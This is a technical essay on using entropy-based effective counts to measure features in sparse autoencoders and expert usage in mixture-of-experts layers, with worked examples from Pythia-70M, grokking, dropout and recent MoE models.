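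### Dictionary size and feature splitting

Feature splitting occurs when an autoencoder uses several latents for what the network represents as one feature. For example, a large dictionary may replace a latent for apostrophes with several latents for apostrophes in particular contexts. The narrower latents may reflect real distinctions in the network, or they may only help the autoencoder reduce its training loss.

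Splitting raises the count even if the network stays the same. When a latent with share s splits into k equally used latents, the entropy rises by s ln k, which multiplies F by k^s. If the largest of the six latents splits into ten equally used ones, F rises from 4.47 to 14.1. If each of the six splits this way, F rises tenfold.

Bereska and colleagues compare the problem to measuring a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter. To test whether F stabilizes, they used networks with 64 hidden neurons trained on multi-task sparse parity. Each input has 12 data bits, divided into three groups of four, and three control bits that select one of the groups. The network must output whether the selected group contains an odd number of ones. The small number of bits limits how many meaningful features there can be.

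They trained autoencoders with 32 to 1,024 latents at four penalty strengths (λ). With λ of at least 0.1, F reached a plateau as the dictionary grew, although λ = 10 suppressed the features entirely. With λ = 0.01, F kept growing across all the sizes tested, which they attribute to feature splitting.

A plateau shows that F no longer depends on the size of the dictionary, but F can still be wrong, because a penalty that removes real features can also produce a plateau. The threshold of 0.1 also doesn't carry over to other networks, because the effect of λ depends on the scale of the activations.

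The training objective itself can favour splitting. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and others on data scattered randomly around two centres in 100 dimensions, so the true number of features was two. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower total loss than the best dictionary with two, for every penalty strength up to about 7. Two latents can capture little more than the centres, while the larger dictionary can also approximate the scatter around them.

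The number of latents that activate at least once did not plateau in one recent test. *ELROND* (2026) trained autoencoders on gradients from an image-generating model, allowing 32 active latents per input. As the dictionary grew from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, the number that ever activated rose from 1,497 to 9,228, increasing by 41% to 49% with each doubling. *ELROND* emphasises that the fraction of latents in use fell from 73% to 14%, so most of the extra capacity went unused. The number that ever activated is an order-0 count, and an order-1 count might have levelled off if the added latents were rarely active.

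Autoencoders can also redistribute activation between latents without changing the reconstruction. In feature absorption, a latent for a general feature does not activate when a more specific latent is active. Shi and colleagues describe a latent for words beginning with S that did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word activated instead.

Their mathematical model of absorption lets us calculate its effect on F. Suppose a general feature is active alone on 10% of inputs and together with a specific feature on another 30%, always with strength 1. With one latent for each feature, the total activations are in the ratio 4 to 3 and F is 1.98. With full absorption, the general latent activates only on the 10%, so the ratio becomes 1 to 3 and F falls to 1.75. If the two percentages are swapped, absorption instead raises F from 1.65 to 1.75. The reconstruction is perfect in every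 case, and absorption always lowers the penalty.

If a dictionary has too few latents, the autoencoder does the opposite of splitting and merges features that tend to occur together, which lowers the count. Shi and colleagues point out that the network itself may merge such features, in which case the merged latent would describe the network correctly.

### The number of neurons needed to avoid interference

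F can be lower than the number of neurons needed to avoid interference, even with a perfect dictionary. Suppose the six latents match six features that can be active in any combination. The features avoid interference only if their directions are all at right angles to each other, which takes six neurons, but F is only 4.47. In a layer with five neurons, ψ would be 0.89, which suggests no superposition, even though some of the six directions must overlap.

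Now suppose the same six features never occur together. The layer then needs only two neurons instead of six, because it can represent the features as six different directions in a plane. The direction of the activation vector identifies the feature, and its length gives the feature's strength. F is still 4.47, because the shares contain no information about which features occur together.

The source coding theorem concerns a different problem, in which a sender transmits symbols one at a time. If someone draws n symbols at random with the six shares as probabilities, about 4.47^n of the possible sequences account for nearly all the probability, so on average each symbol is as hard to encode as one chosen from 4.47 equally likely symbols. But a neuron is not a symbol. By a formula from Shi and colleagues, a neuron with activations between −1 and 1 that can be read in steps of 0.1 can signal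 21 different messages, so a single neuron could transmit any of the six symbols. The theorem also doesn't account for the strength of each feature, which the network may need to preserve.

Bereska and colleagues give the example of a network with 1,000 interpretable features that might need only 50 neurons because most features are rarely active. Rare activation makes interference less frequent, but 1,000 directions in 50 dimensions must overlap, so overlapping features still interfere when they are active together.

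They also list, among the properties of Shannon entropy, that adding a feature always increases the count. This is true if all the features have equal shares before and after. It is false in general. Ten equally active features have a count of 10. If an eleventh feature takes 90% of the total activation, each of the original ten has a share of 1%, and

H = 0.9 × ln(1/0.9) + 0.1 × ln 100 = 0.555

so F = exp(0.555) = 1.74. The network can still be using the original ten features exactly as before.

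More generally, adding a feature with share s changes the count from F to

F^(1 − s) × exp(−s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s))

The count starts at 10, peaks at 11 when the new feature has the same share as the others, and drops below 10 when the new feature's share exceeds about 24%. Only order 0 avoids this drop. With the 90% feature, the order-2 count falls even further, to 1.23. A drop in F can therefore mean that a network has lost features, or only that one feature has become much more active.

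### What the size of an activation measures

Bereska and colleagues justify using absolute activations by arguing that the L1 penalty makes each latent's magnitude proportional to its marginal contribution to the reconstruction, but the conditions for minimising the loss don't support this claim.

Consider one input x, and let d_i be the decoder direction of latent i. The residual r = x − x′ is the part of the input that the reconstruction misses. Raising z_i slightly reduces the squared error at a rate of 2d_i · r and increases the penalty at a rate of λ. If latent i is active at the minimum, the two rates must be equal, because otherwise a small change in z_i would lower the loss. Hence

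d_i · r = λ/2 for every active latent

For an inactive latent, d_i · r is at most λ/2. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) gives the equivalent condition for the lasso, a statistical method with the same kind of loss. Its constant is λ because the lasso formula halves the squared error.

A latent's marginal contribution is the improvement from activating it slightly more. At the minimum, all active latents have the same marginal contribution, regardless of how strongly they are activated.

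The formula that Bereska and colleagues derive is |z_i| = |d_i · r_(−i)|/λ, where r_(−i) is what remains of the input after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. For directions of length 1, the condition above instead gives

z_i = d_i · r_(−i) − λ/2

The difference is clearest when λ is close to zero, where the original formula gives very large activations and the corrected one gives the ordinary projection of the remainder onto d_i.

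For example, suppose an input contains two features with perpendicular directions and strengths of 3 and 1, and λ is 0.4.

| Quantity | Stronger feature | Weaker feature |
|---|---|---|
| activation at the minimum | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| activation by the published formula | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| dot product with the residual | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| penalty paid | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| reduction in loss from including the latent | 7.84 | 0.64 |

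The reduction in loss in the last row is the square of the activation, and this holds for any latent with a direction of length 1 when the other activations are fixed. If shares are meant to reflect how much each latent contributes to the training objective, they should therefore be computed from squared activations, which Bereska and colleagues reject. With absolute activations, each latent's share of the total activation is exactly its share of the total penalty. This fits their description of the shares as parts of a budget, but a latent's share of the penalty isn't necessarily proportional to how much it reduces the loss.

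The penalty also distorts the shares. It subtracts the same amount, λ/2, from both activations in the example, removing 7% of the stronger feature and 20% of the weaker one. This lowers the count from 1.75 to 1.70, and it would eliminate any feature with a strength below 0.2. The effect can be large in practice. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) reports a loss of about 25% in magnitude for an autoencoder with an ordinary L1 penalty and about 22 active latents per token.

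These conditions describe the exact minimum for each input, which a real encoder only approximates with a single layer of weights. Bereska and colleagues rely on the same idealisation in their argument.

Tibshirani's results also imply that when the minimum is unique, the number of active latents can't exceed the number of dimensions, N. An exact per-input count would therefore be at most N, and F can exceed N only if different inputs activate different latents.

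When the minimum is not unique, the count may not be well defined. Tibshirani describes two algorithms that found different solutions to the same problem. One solution had absolute coefficients of 0.893, 0.620, 0.375 and 0.497, and the other had 0.893, 0.869, 0.624 and 0. Both fit the data equally well and had the same total penalty, but their order-1 counts were 3.80 and 2.96. Exact ties are unlikely with trained weights, but near-ties may be common because dictionaries often contain near-duplicates. In some of the autoencoders that Chaudhry and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B, the most similar pair of latents had a cosine similarity of 1.000.

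A latent can also be important for reconstruction without affecting the network's behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe an autoencoder that used 593 latents for one high-variance direction, even though altering that direction after the first token had no effect on the network's behaviour. An autoencoder trained to preserve the network's output used only two latents for the same direction.

### Comparing counts instead of reading them literally

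Bereska and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems and recommend using F for comparisons, not as an absolute number of features. They argue that comparisons between networks are meaningful if the autoencoder settings are identical, even though other settings would shift all the counts. They also describe F as the effective size of the alphabet a layer uses for internal communication, which is closer to what the source coding theorem supports than interpreting F as a number of neurons.

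This reply works only if the autoencoder's errors affect the networks in a similar way, which identical settings don't guarantee. Suppose a second network has the same two features as in the example above, but all its activations are a tenth as large, so the strengths are 0.3 and 0.1. The same penalty reduces them to 0.1 and 0, and the count is 1 instead of 1.70. Chaudhry and colleagues remove this problem by rescaling every activation vector to the same length before training. Differences in splitting are harder to remove because they depend on how each network arranges its features.

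The choice of autoencoder can change the count as much as a real difference between networks might. Chaudhry and colleagues trained two types of autoencoder, each with 4,096 latents, on the same layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The TopK type kept only the 128 largest activations per token. Their own type gave each latent a separate penalty based on its average activity and added a small penalty on squared activations.

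They report the entropy of the latents' firing rates divided by its maximum, ln 4,096. Raising 4,096 to the power of this value turns it into an order-1 count:

| Quantity | TopK | Adaptive penalty |
|---|---|---|
| active latents per token | 128 | 127.5 |
| variance explained | 90.4% | 85.4% |
| latents that ever activate | about 3,600 | about 3,970 |
| normalised entropy | 0.755 | 0.899 |
| order-1 count | 534 | 1,768 |
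| count per neuron (512 neurons) | 1.04 | 3.45 |

The order-1 counts differ by a factor of 3.3, although the network, layer and dictionary size are the same. The counts imply almost no superposition with one autoencoder and more than three features per neuron with the other. They use shares based on how often latents activate, so they aren't identical to F, but F depends on the autoencoder in the same way. Random variation in training can't explain the gap, because the normalised entropy ranged only from 0.754 to 0.757 across training runs for TopK and from 0.893 to 0.909 for the adaptive type.

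Part of the higher count may come from groups of similar latents, so it isn't necessarily closer to the truth. A penalty on squared activations favours sharing activation among similar latents, since the squares of two activations of 1.4 add up to half the square of one activation of 2.8. In a related comparison with about 32 active latents per token, the directions were more similar in the adaptive autoencoders than in the TopK ones, with 90th-percentile similarities of 0.63 and 0.33 respectively.

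Chaudhry and colleagues give a different explanation, that their method penalises very active latents more heavily. But their formula penalises these latents less.

### Other counts of latents

Several other papers use effective counts or thresholds to evaluate autoencoders. Chaudhry and colleagues define an order-2 count, which they call "effective sample size", using shares computed from each latent's average activation. They use it to check whether a few latents have come to dominate during training. Like any order-2 count, it is less sensitive than F to a long tail of rare latents, but splitting a dominant latent would still raise it.

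*SharedSAE* (2026) trains one dictionary for four language models and also uses an inverse Simpson index, but to count how many of the models effectively use each latent. A value of 4 means that all four select the latent equally often.

The entropy measure counts duplicate latents separately, but a threshold can remove them. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) calls a latent dead if it is active on fewer than one input in a million, and a duplicate if its direction nearly matches another latent's. Multiplying the dictionary size by the fraction of latents that are neither dead nor duplicates gives a count of usable latents. This count treats a latent active on one input in 100,000 the same as one active on one input in ten, so it describes the contents of the dictionary better than it describes how the network uses them.

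The 2025 paper *From Flat to Hierarchical* accounts for correlations between latents by computing the effective rank of ZᵀZ, where Z is the matrix of latent activations for all inputs. The entries of ZᵀZ measure how strongly each pair of latents is active together. Two latents that always have identical activations have an effective rank of 1, while F counts them as 2.

Bereska and colleagues tried a similar approach to detect splitting but abandoned it because they expected the rank to be at most N. The rank of the latents' own activations can exceed N, as in the pentagon example.

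Effective rank still can't detect splitting when the parts activate on different inputs. Shi and colleagues describe a case in GPT-2 small where at least ten latents together represented a single two-valued property, the order in which two names appeared in a sentence. The latents activated on small, mostly separate sets of prompts, so their activations were almost uncorrelated, and both effective rank and F would count them as separate features.

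## What the entropy measure found in Pythia-70M and in networks during training

Pythia-70M has six layers and a width of 512. Bereska and colleagues measured it with autoencoders that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had trained for *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a study of how latents cause particular model behaviours. Each layer has three autoencoders, one each for the output of the attention block, the output of the feed-forward block (MLP), and the residual stream. Each autoencoder has 32,768 latents.

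The researchers took 20,000 samples from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and cut each to 512 characters. They calculated a pooled order-1 count for each autoencoder.

### Two different counts for one block

In MLP 1, the second feed-forward block (numbering starts at 0), about 21,000 latents activated at least once. Their order-1 count was 5,600, or 11 times the width. But the same paper reports a peak of about 10,000 for MLP 1, or 20 times the width, and doesn't explain the difference.

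The two figures may come from different amounts of text, since the count levelled off only at about 20,000 samples. They may also refer to different blocks, or one calculation may have included a single very active latent that the other left out. If 10,000 is the count without this latent, adding it with a 10% share lowers the count to 10,000^0.9 × exp(0.325), or about 5,500. Leaving out the first token of each text, where massive activations often occur, could exclude such a latent.

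Both figures are well above 512, the width of the block's output. The block computes that output from 2,048 hidden neurons, and the figures are still 2.7 and 4.9 times that number.

### The profile over layers

Feed-forward blocks had the highest counts, followed by the residual stream and then attention. Across the layers, the counts rose to a peak at MLP 1, fell in the middle layers, rose again and fell in the last ones.

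Bereska and colleagues compare this profile with intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point among the activations. They cite a 2019 study by Ansuini and others, who found that intrinsic dimension rises and then falls through the layers of image classifiers. This matches the profile only partially, because the profile rises twice. Bereska and colleagues did not measure intrinsic dimension in Pythia-70M.

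The effective count and the intrinsic dimension can also differ greatly. Suppose a layer has 1,000 equally used features with directions spaced evenly around a circle, and each input activates one of them with strength 1. The effective count is 1,000, but the activations lie on a circle, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1.

The profile may partly reflect how well each autoencoder trained. Marks and colleagues published the percentage of live latents, meaning those that activated at least once in a test batch. On average, 34% were live for the feed-forward blocks, 33% for the residual stream and 16% for attention, which is the same order as the effective counts. An earlier release for the same model, described in the Alignment Forum post *some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning*, included two other sets of autoencoders for the feed-forward blocks:

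| Feed-forward block | Live latents, earlier set of 8,192 | Live latents, earlier set of 32,768 | Live latents, set used for the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 0 | 99.8% | 17.4% | 40% |
| MLP 1 | 88.7% | 15.9% | 44% |
| MLP 2 | 58.7% | 11.8% | 31% |
| MLP 3 | 58.8% | 22.6% | 25% |
| MLP 4 | 80.6% | 19.0% | 29% |
| MLP 5 | 67.2% | 13.0% | 35% |

The last column peaks at MLP 1, falls and rises again, much like the effective counts, although it doesn't fall at the end. The other two columns peak at MLP 0 and MLP 3. All three columns describe the same model, so which layer has the most live latents depends on the autoencoders. According to the post, both earlier sets had problems, including a penalty that was probably too strong in the larger one, so the last column may be the most reliable. The number of live latents is an order-0 count. The order-1 count could be more stable, but nobody seems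 to have compared it across the three sets.

Other work suggests that training affects these numbers. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found that autoencoders for feed-forward layers had many dead latents except in the early layers. Using separate weights for the encoder and decoder kept more latents alive. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, trained standard autoencoders with 196,608 latents on one feed-forward layer of Pythia-2.8B. Making the penalty 3.5 times as strong raised the share of live latents from 43% to 96% and lowered the average number active per token from 64.5 to 20.

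An autoencoder can use nearly all of its latents but use them very unevenly. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a TopK autoencoder used 99.3% of its latents at least once in a million tokens, but 75% of them were nearly dead. A variant with a different training objective used its latents almost equally, which would give a much higher order-1 count.

Activation scale is a less likely explanation for the Pythia profile. Activations grow through the layers, and the Alignment Forum post suggests that this may be why its autoencoders were worse in later layers. But the training objective in *Sparse Feature Circuits* uses the distance between the activations and their reconstruction, not the squared distance, so doubling all the activations doubles both the error and the penalty and leaves the best balance between them unchanged. Other text could change all the counts, but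 the choice of text can't explain the differences between layers because every layer processed the same samples.

### Larger models

No entropy counts appear to have been published for larger language models as of late 2026. Bereska and colleagues left models with billions of parameters to future work. In a September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues compare seven quantities that researchers call capacity, none of which is the entropy count.

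Recent papers on other models report raw feature counts instead. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports tens to hundreds of thousands of features in each of several models with widths of 2,560 to 5,120, using a method that doesn't require training an autoencoder. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found 82,525 live latents in autoencoders trained on the 18 layers of Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, and describes this as massive superposition. But the autoencoders had only 82,944 latents in total (4,608 per layer), and 99.5% of them were live, so the count mostly reflects the dictionary size the researchers chose.

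### How much activation scale can change the count

Bereska and colleagues also used the measure to compare small networks trained in different ways. The autoencoders in these experiments minimise the squared error, usually with λ = 0.1, so their counts depend on the scale of the activations.

Suppose a layer has ten features with perpendicular directions and strengths of 0.1, 0.2, up to 1, all active equally often. The penalty subtracts 0.05 from each activation, and the order-1 count is 8.3. Halving the activations lowers the count only slightly, to 7.8. Shrinking them to a tenth of their original size removes the five weakest features and almost halves the count, to 4.4.

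### Dropout

Dropout is a training method that switches off random neurons at each step. Earlier research found that it makes networks spread each feature over several neurons, so the feature survives when some are off. One might therefore expect dropout to increase the measured superposition.

Bereska and colleagues trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on the sparse parity task described in the previous section, with dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. The effective number of features fell steadily as the dropout rate rose, by up to 50%, and the drop was largest in narrow networks. The researchers suggest that redundant copies of important features take up space, so the network drops less important features.

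The effect on narrow networks fits this explanation, but accuracy also fell as dropout increased. Some networks may have had fewer features because they failed to learn part of the task, whether or not they stored the rest redundantly. Dropout can also change the size of the activations. The example above suggests that only a large change would account for a 50% drop, and training the autoencoders on rescaled activations would test this possibility. The task data were the same at every dropout rate, so they can't explain the trend.

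### Algorithmic tasks

Tracr compiles a short program into transformer weights, so researchers know how the network solves its task. Bereska and colleagues used it to build one network that reverses a sequence and another that sorts it, and they also trained transformers of the same design from scratch. The sequences had at most five tokens, each a number from 1 to 5. The team then forced the activations through progressively narrower layers and measured the effective number of features using autoencoders with 100 latents.

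The effective feature count settled at about 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting, in both the compiled and the trained networks. With its original 45 dimensions, the compiled reversal network had only about 0.3 effective features per dimension. Narrowing the layer raised this ratio to 1 but no further. Past that point, the count fell with the width, and accuracy declined and then collapsed.

Bereska and colleagues attribute the limit to a lack of sparsity, because reversing or sorting a sequence requires many features on every input. But a lack of sparsity also limits the autoencoder. As the previous section explained, for a layer with N dimensions, an ideal autoencoder normally activates at most N latents per input. If every input activates the same latents, the pooled count can't exceed N either, even if the network represents more features.

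The accuracy results are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the autoencoder. The networks began to fail at about the width where the count equaled the number of dimensions, which suggests that they needed that many dimensions. Activation scale probably doesn't explain why the compiled and trained networks agree, since their activations needn't have the same scale. Longer sequences or a larger vocabulary could give different counts.

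### Grokking

Grokking is a sudden improvement on unseen examples long after a network has memorised its training data. Bereska and colleagues trained a network with 48 hidden neurons to add two numbers modulo 53, using 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs. They saved 100 checkpoints over 25,000 training steps. The effective count fell sharply when the network began to generalise, at a point labelled epoch 60 in the paper (probably the 60th checkpoint). They interpret the drop as a change from storing many separate answers to using a general rule.

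They compared the feature count with the local learning coefficient, which measures model complexity by how the loss changes when random noise moves the weights away from their trained values. The coefficient rose early in training and then declined smoothly. Its correlation with the feature count was 0.908.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because any two quantities that fall during training will be correlated. For example, a quantity that drops once, after checkpoint 60 of 100, has a correlation of 0.85 with one that falls in a straight line. The reported p-value, below 0.001, is also hard to interpret because neighbouring checkpoints are not independent.

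The timing of the drop is more informative, but the experiment used only one random seed. Training also included weight decay, which may have shrunk the activations around the same time and so lowered the count without changing the features. The autoencoders may also have fit the activations better at some checkpoints than at others. Repeating the measurement with rescaled activations and reporting the reconstruction error at each checkpoint would help rule out both explanations.

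### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause mistakes. Elhage and colleagues had linked superposition to vulnerability to such attacks, which suggests that adversarial training should always lower the feature count. Bereska and colleagues tested this prediction on image classifiers and found that the count rose in some cases and fell in others.

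With two classes, feature counts rose to as much as double, while with ten they fell by up to 60%. Single-hidden-layer networks with 8 neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, a common image network, counts fell by up to 50% in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. The rise in the deep layers disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide. Some results didn't fit the pattern, such as counts that rose under moderate adversarial training but fell under stronger training.

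Part of the increase may come from including attacked images in the data. The researchers measured each network on both clean images and images attacked at the strength used in training, then combined the two when estimating trends. Attacks can change the number of active latents even if the network stays the same. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, a strong attack raised the average number of active latents in the last stage of a ResNet-18 from 126 to 351. Counts from clean images are therefore better evidence of a change in the network's features. In Bereska and colleagues' experiments, the difference between clean and attacked images ranged from negligible to substantial.

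Adversarial training can also change the distribution of activations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* standardises each network's activations before training the autoencoders, but Bereska and colleagues don't list this step among their settings. Differences in scale or in autoencoder quality could therefore have contributed to the changes in either direction.

The paper that standardised the activations instead found that adversarial training reduced superposition in toy networks. In ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, autoencoders with the same number of active latents reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which the paper interprets as less superposition. The two studies may be compatible, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and Bereska and colleagues also found lower counts on harder tasks. But reconstruction error doesn't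 measure the number of features. If adversarial training concentrated the activations' variance in fewer directions, the same number of latents could reconstruct them more accurately even if just as many features overlapped.

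## Counting experts in one mixture-of-experts layer

Experts are easier to identify than features. Developers build them as separate subnetworks, and the router's output shows which ones each token uses, so researchers don't need a sparse autoencoder to find them. Researchers still have to choose which quantity to use to calculate each expert's share, and whether to count experts for each token or over a whole dataset.

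### How a layer routes a token

Suppose a layer has eight experts and runs two of them for each token. Routing takes five steps:

1. The router multiplies the token's activation vector by a learned matrix, which gives one score per expert. For example, the scores might be 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.
2. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. This gives probabilities of 0.46 and 0.17 for the first two experts and 0.06 for each of the other six.
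3. Top-k selection keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities, here the first two.
4. The router rescales the selected probabilities so that they sum to 1, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27.
5. The layer runs the two selected experts and adds up their outputs, multiplied by these weights.

Some routers select experts first and apply softmax afterwards, as *MoRE* (Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà, 2026) describes. This gives the same weights, because the rescaling in step 4 cancels the unselected experts' contribution to the total.

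Top-p selection takes the smallest group of experts whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the number of experts varies between tokens. With p = 0.7, the example token would use four experts. In a soft mixture, every expert runs and only the weights differ.

### Three kinds of share

The router's probabilities, the tokens each expert receives and the final weights can all serve as shares. They give different counts for the example token:

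| Shares made from | Shares | Order-1 count |
|---|---|---|
| router probabilities before selection | 0.46, 0.17 and six of 0.06 | 5.4 |
| tokens received | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 |
| weights after selection | 0.73, 0.27 | 1.8 |

The count of 5.4 measures how evenly the router spreads its probability across the experts, and most of that count comes from experts that never ran. The count of 2 measures how the layer divides its computation, and the count of 1.8 also reflects how much each expert's output contributes.

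The counts from probabilities and from tokens received can still differ after pooling. Suppose the router gives two experts a probability of 0.13 each on every token and divides the rest equally among the other six. The pooled count from probabilities is almost exactly 8, but the pooled count from tokens received is 2 because top-2 selection always picks the same two experts.

Top-k selection also limits the values these counts can take. Each token goes to exactly k experts, so the per-token count from tokens received is always k, and the per-token count from weights must lie between 1 and k. A pooled count from tokens received is at least k, because no expert can receive more than 1/k of the assignments.

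Some layers also have a shared expert that runs on every token, and including it changes the count considerably. Nemotron-3-Nano, a language model from NVIDIA, has 128 routed experts and one shared expert per layer, and runs five routed experts and the shared one for each token. If the router used its 128 experts equally, the count would be 128 without the shared expert and about 89 with it, because the shared expert alone accounts for a sixth of all expert runs.

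### Per-token and pooled counts

One router over eight experts receives four equally common kinds of token and sends each kind to a different pair of experts, weighting the two equally. Another router, also over eight experts, weights all eight equally for every token.

| Router | Per-token count | Pooled count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| four kinds of token, four separate pairs | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| all eight experts for every token | 8 | 8 | 1 |

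Both routers have the same pooled count. The ratio, which ecologists call beta, distinguishes them because it counts distinct routing patterns. The first router has four patterns and the second has one.

This interpretation is exact only when the patterns are equally common and share no experts. If one kind of token made up 70% of the data and the other three 10% each, the pooled count would be 5.1 and the ratio 2.6. Eight experts can form 28 different, overlapping pairs, but a router that used all 28 equally often would have a per-token count of 2, a pooled count of 8 and a ratio of only 4. The ratio can't exceed the number of experts divided by k, however many combinations the router uses.

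At order 1, the natural logarithm of the ratio is the pooled entropy minus the average per-token entropy. This difference is the mutual information between tokens and experts, which measures how much knowing the token reduces uncertainty about the expert. The calculation requires averaging the per-token entropies before taking the exponential.

Averaging the per-token counts directly gives a higher result whenever the counts differ, as in the earlier example of two inputs with counts of 1 and 100. That average describes how many experts a typical token uses, but dividing the pooled count by it doesn't give the number of patterns.

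### Why normalised entropy looks too high

Many papers divide the entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of units M, to get a value between 0 and 1. It is tempting to read this as the fraction of units in use, but the count is M raised to the power of the normalised entropy, and the same value corresponds to very different fractions in layers of different sizes:

| Units | Normalised entropy if half are used equally | Count at a normalised entropy of 0.893 | Fraction of units |
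|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.67 | 6.4 | 80% |
| 128 | 0.86 | 76 | 60% |
| 4,096 | 0.92 | 1,680 | 41% |

The value of 0.893 comes from Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *∞-MoE*. Their model replaces separate experts with one large feed-forward layer, and a router chooses which neurons to activate for each token, so the units are neurons. The layer has 3,072 neurons in the smaller model and 4,096 in the larger one, so the count would be about 1,300 and 1,680, respectively.

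During training, the normalised entropy fell from 0.966 after 5,000 steps to 0.893 after 15,000, then stayed there. Takashiro and colleagues describe this as stabilising at a high value. For 4,096 neurons, these entropies correspond to effective counts of about 3,090 and 1,680, so the count fell by 46% while the normalised entropy fell by only 8%.

Normalised entropy also has a minimum of 0.833 for this router. Each sample activates a quarter of the neurons, so even a router that always chose the same ones would have a count of 1,024. The measured value of 0.893 is therefore closer to complete collapse than to equal use.

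Veselý and Jitaru (2026), in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, avoid the first problem with a different formula. With H for the normalised entropy, usage is

U = (M^H − 1) / (M − 1)

Usage is the effective count minus 1, divided by the number of experts minus 1. It is 0% if one expert has all the weight and 100% if all experts have equal weight. For 4,096 units and a normalised entropy of 0.893, usage is 41%. Subtracting 1 matters more in small layers. In a layer of 8 experts, an effective count of 2 is 25% of the experts but 14% usage.

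Veselý and Jitaru study soft mixtures, where the count is at least 1. If the count is computed from the tokens each expert receives under top-k selection, it is at least k, so the equivalent formula would be (count − k)/(M − k).

The paper reports local usage, which averages U over inputs, and global usage, which applies the formula to the average weights. These correspond to per-input and pooled counts, and local usage can exceed global usage because it averages counts directly. In one comparison, the paper combined several routers using either the ordinary average or the geometric mean of their weights. The geometric mean put nearly all the weight on very few experts for each input, but global usage stayed approximately uniform, so global usage alone would not have shown the difference between the two methods.

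### The busiest expert

Engineers often report maximum violation, or MaxVio, instead of an effective count. MaxVio is the load of the busiest expert divided by the average load, minus 1. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025) credits the measure to a 2024 paper by Wang and others. The busiest expert matters because experts run in parallel on several devices, and the other devices have to wait for the slowest one.

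MaxVio can be converted into the Hill number of infinite order, which is one divided by the largest share:

infinite-order count = M / (1 + MaxVio)

*Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses a language model with 7.5 billion parameters and 256 routed experts per layer, six of which run for each token. In this model, a MaxVio of 5.96 means that the busiest expert has 6.96 times the average load, so the infinite-order count is about 37 experts.

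Like any infinite-order count, this one depends only on the largest share. Suppose a layer has 128 experts. In one case, 64 are used equally and the rest are never used. In another, one expert has twice the average load and the other 127 share the rest equally. MaxVio is 1 in both cases, but the order-1 counts are 64 and 127.6. MaxVio can show that an expert is overloaded, but not how many are idle.

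MaxVio also depends on how much data the loads are summed over. In the layer with four kinds of token and four pairs of experts, MaxVio is 3 for a batch containing only one kind and 0 over all four kinds. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* therefore reports both a global value, from all the tokens in a training step, and a local value, averaged over the small batches that each group of devices processes. The 5.96 is a local value for the worst-balanced layer. If the small batches are equal in size, the average local value can't be lower than the global one.

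Other papers use longer windows or different units. *Grouter* (2026) adds up each expert's tokens over the entire training run, which could hide an expert that was busy early on and idle later. *Function Over Form* (2026) measures the load on each device instead of each expert. Without its method for copying busy experts, MaxVio stayed below 1 during training on 100 billion tokens, so no device processed more than twice the average load. The experts on one device can still have very unequal loads, because this measure includes only their total.

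### Counts in large language models

The designs of recent models allow a wide range of pooled counts. This table uses the numbers of experts that Wong and colleagues list, and applies to counts from tokens received:

| Model | Experts per layer | Experts per token (lowest pooled count) | Lowest normalised entropy | Highest ratio of pooled to per-token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8 | 2 | 0.33 | 4 |
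| gpt-oss-120b | 128 | 4 | 0.29 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 128 | 8 | 0.43 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 8 | 0.38 | 32 |
| Kimi K2 | 384 | 8 | 0.35 | 48 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 512 | 10 | 0.37 | 51 |

A layer can effectively use far fewer experts than it has. In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026) measured the entropy of how tokens were distributed across experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and runs eight per token in each layer. The maximum entropy for such a layer is 7 bits. An entropy of 5.5 bits, for example, would be 0.79 when normalised, but the effective count would be only about 45 experts.

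Experts that receive few tokens in this measurement may still be useful on other text. The researchers used Hebrew and English text from TED talks and a translation dataset. This text contains little code or mathematics, both of which are in the model's training data. If some experts mainly process code, they would receive few tokens here. A pooled count depends on the dataset as well as the layer, so a low count on one kind of text doesn't show that the other experts are wasted.

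Comparing the same content in different languages reduces this problem. Bar Joseph and colleagues ran 1,300 passages through Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Nano in both Hebrew and English. In the final layers of both models, Hebrew tokens went to a much narrower group of experts than English tokens. Japanese showed a similar pattern. Further training on 60% Hebrew and 40% English text largely removed the difference between Hebrew and English in Nemotron and reduced it in Qwen3. Performance on Hebrew tasks also improved.

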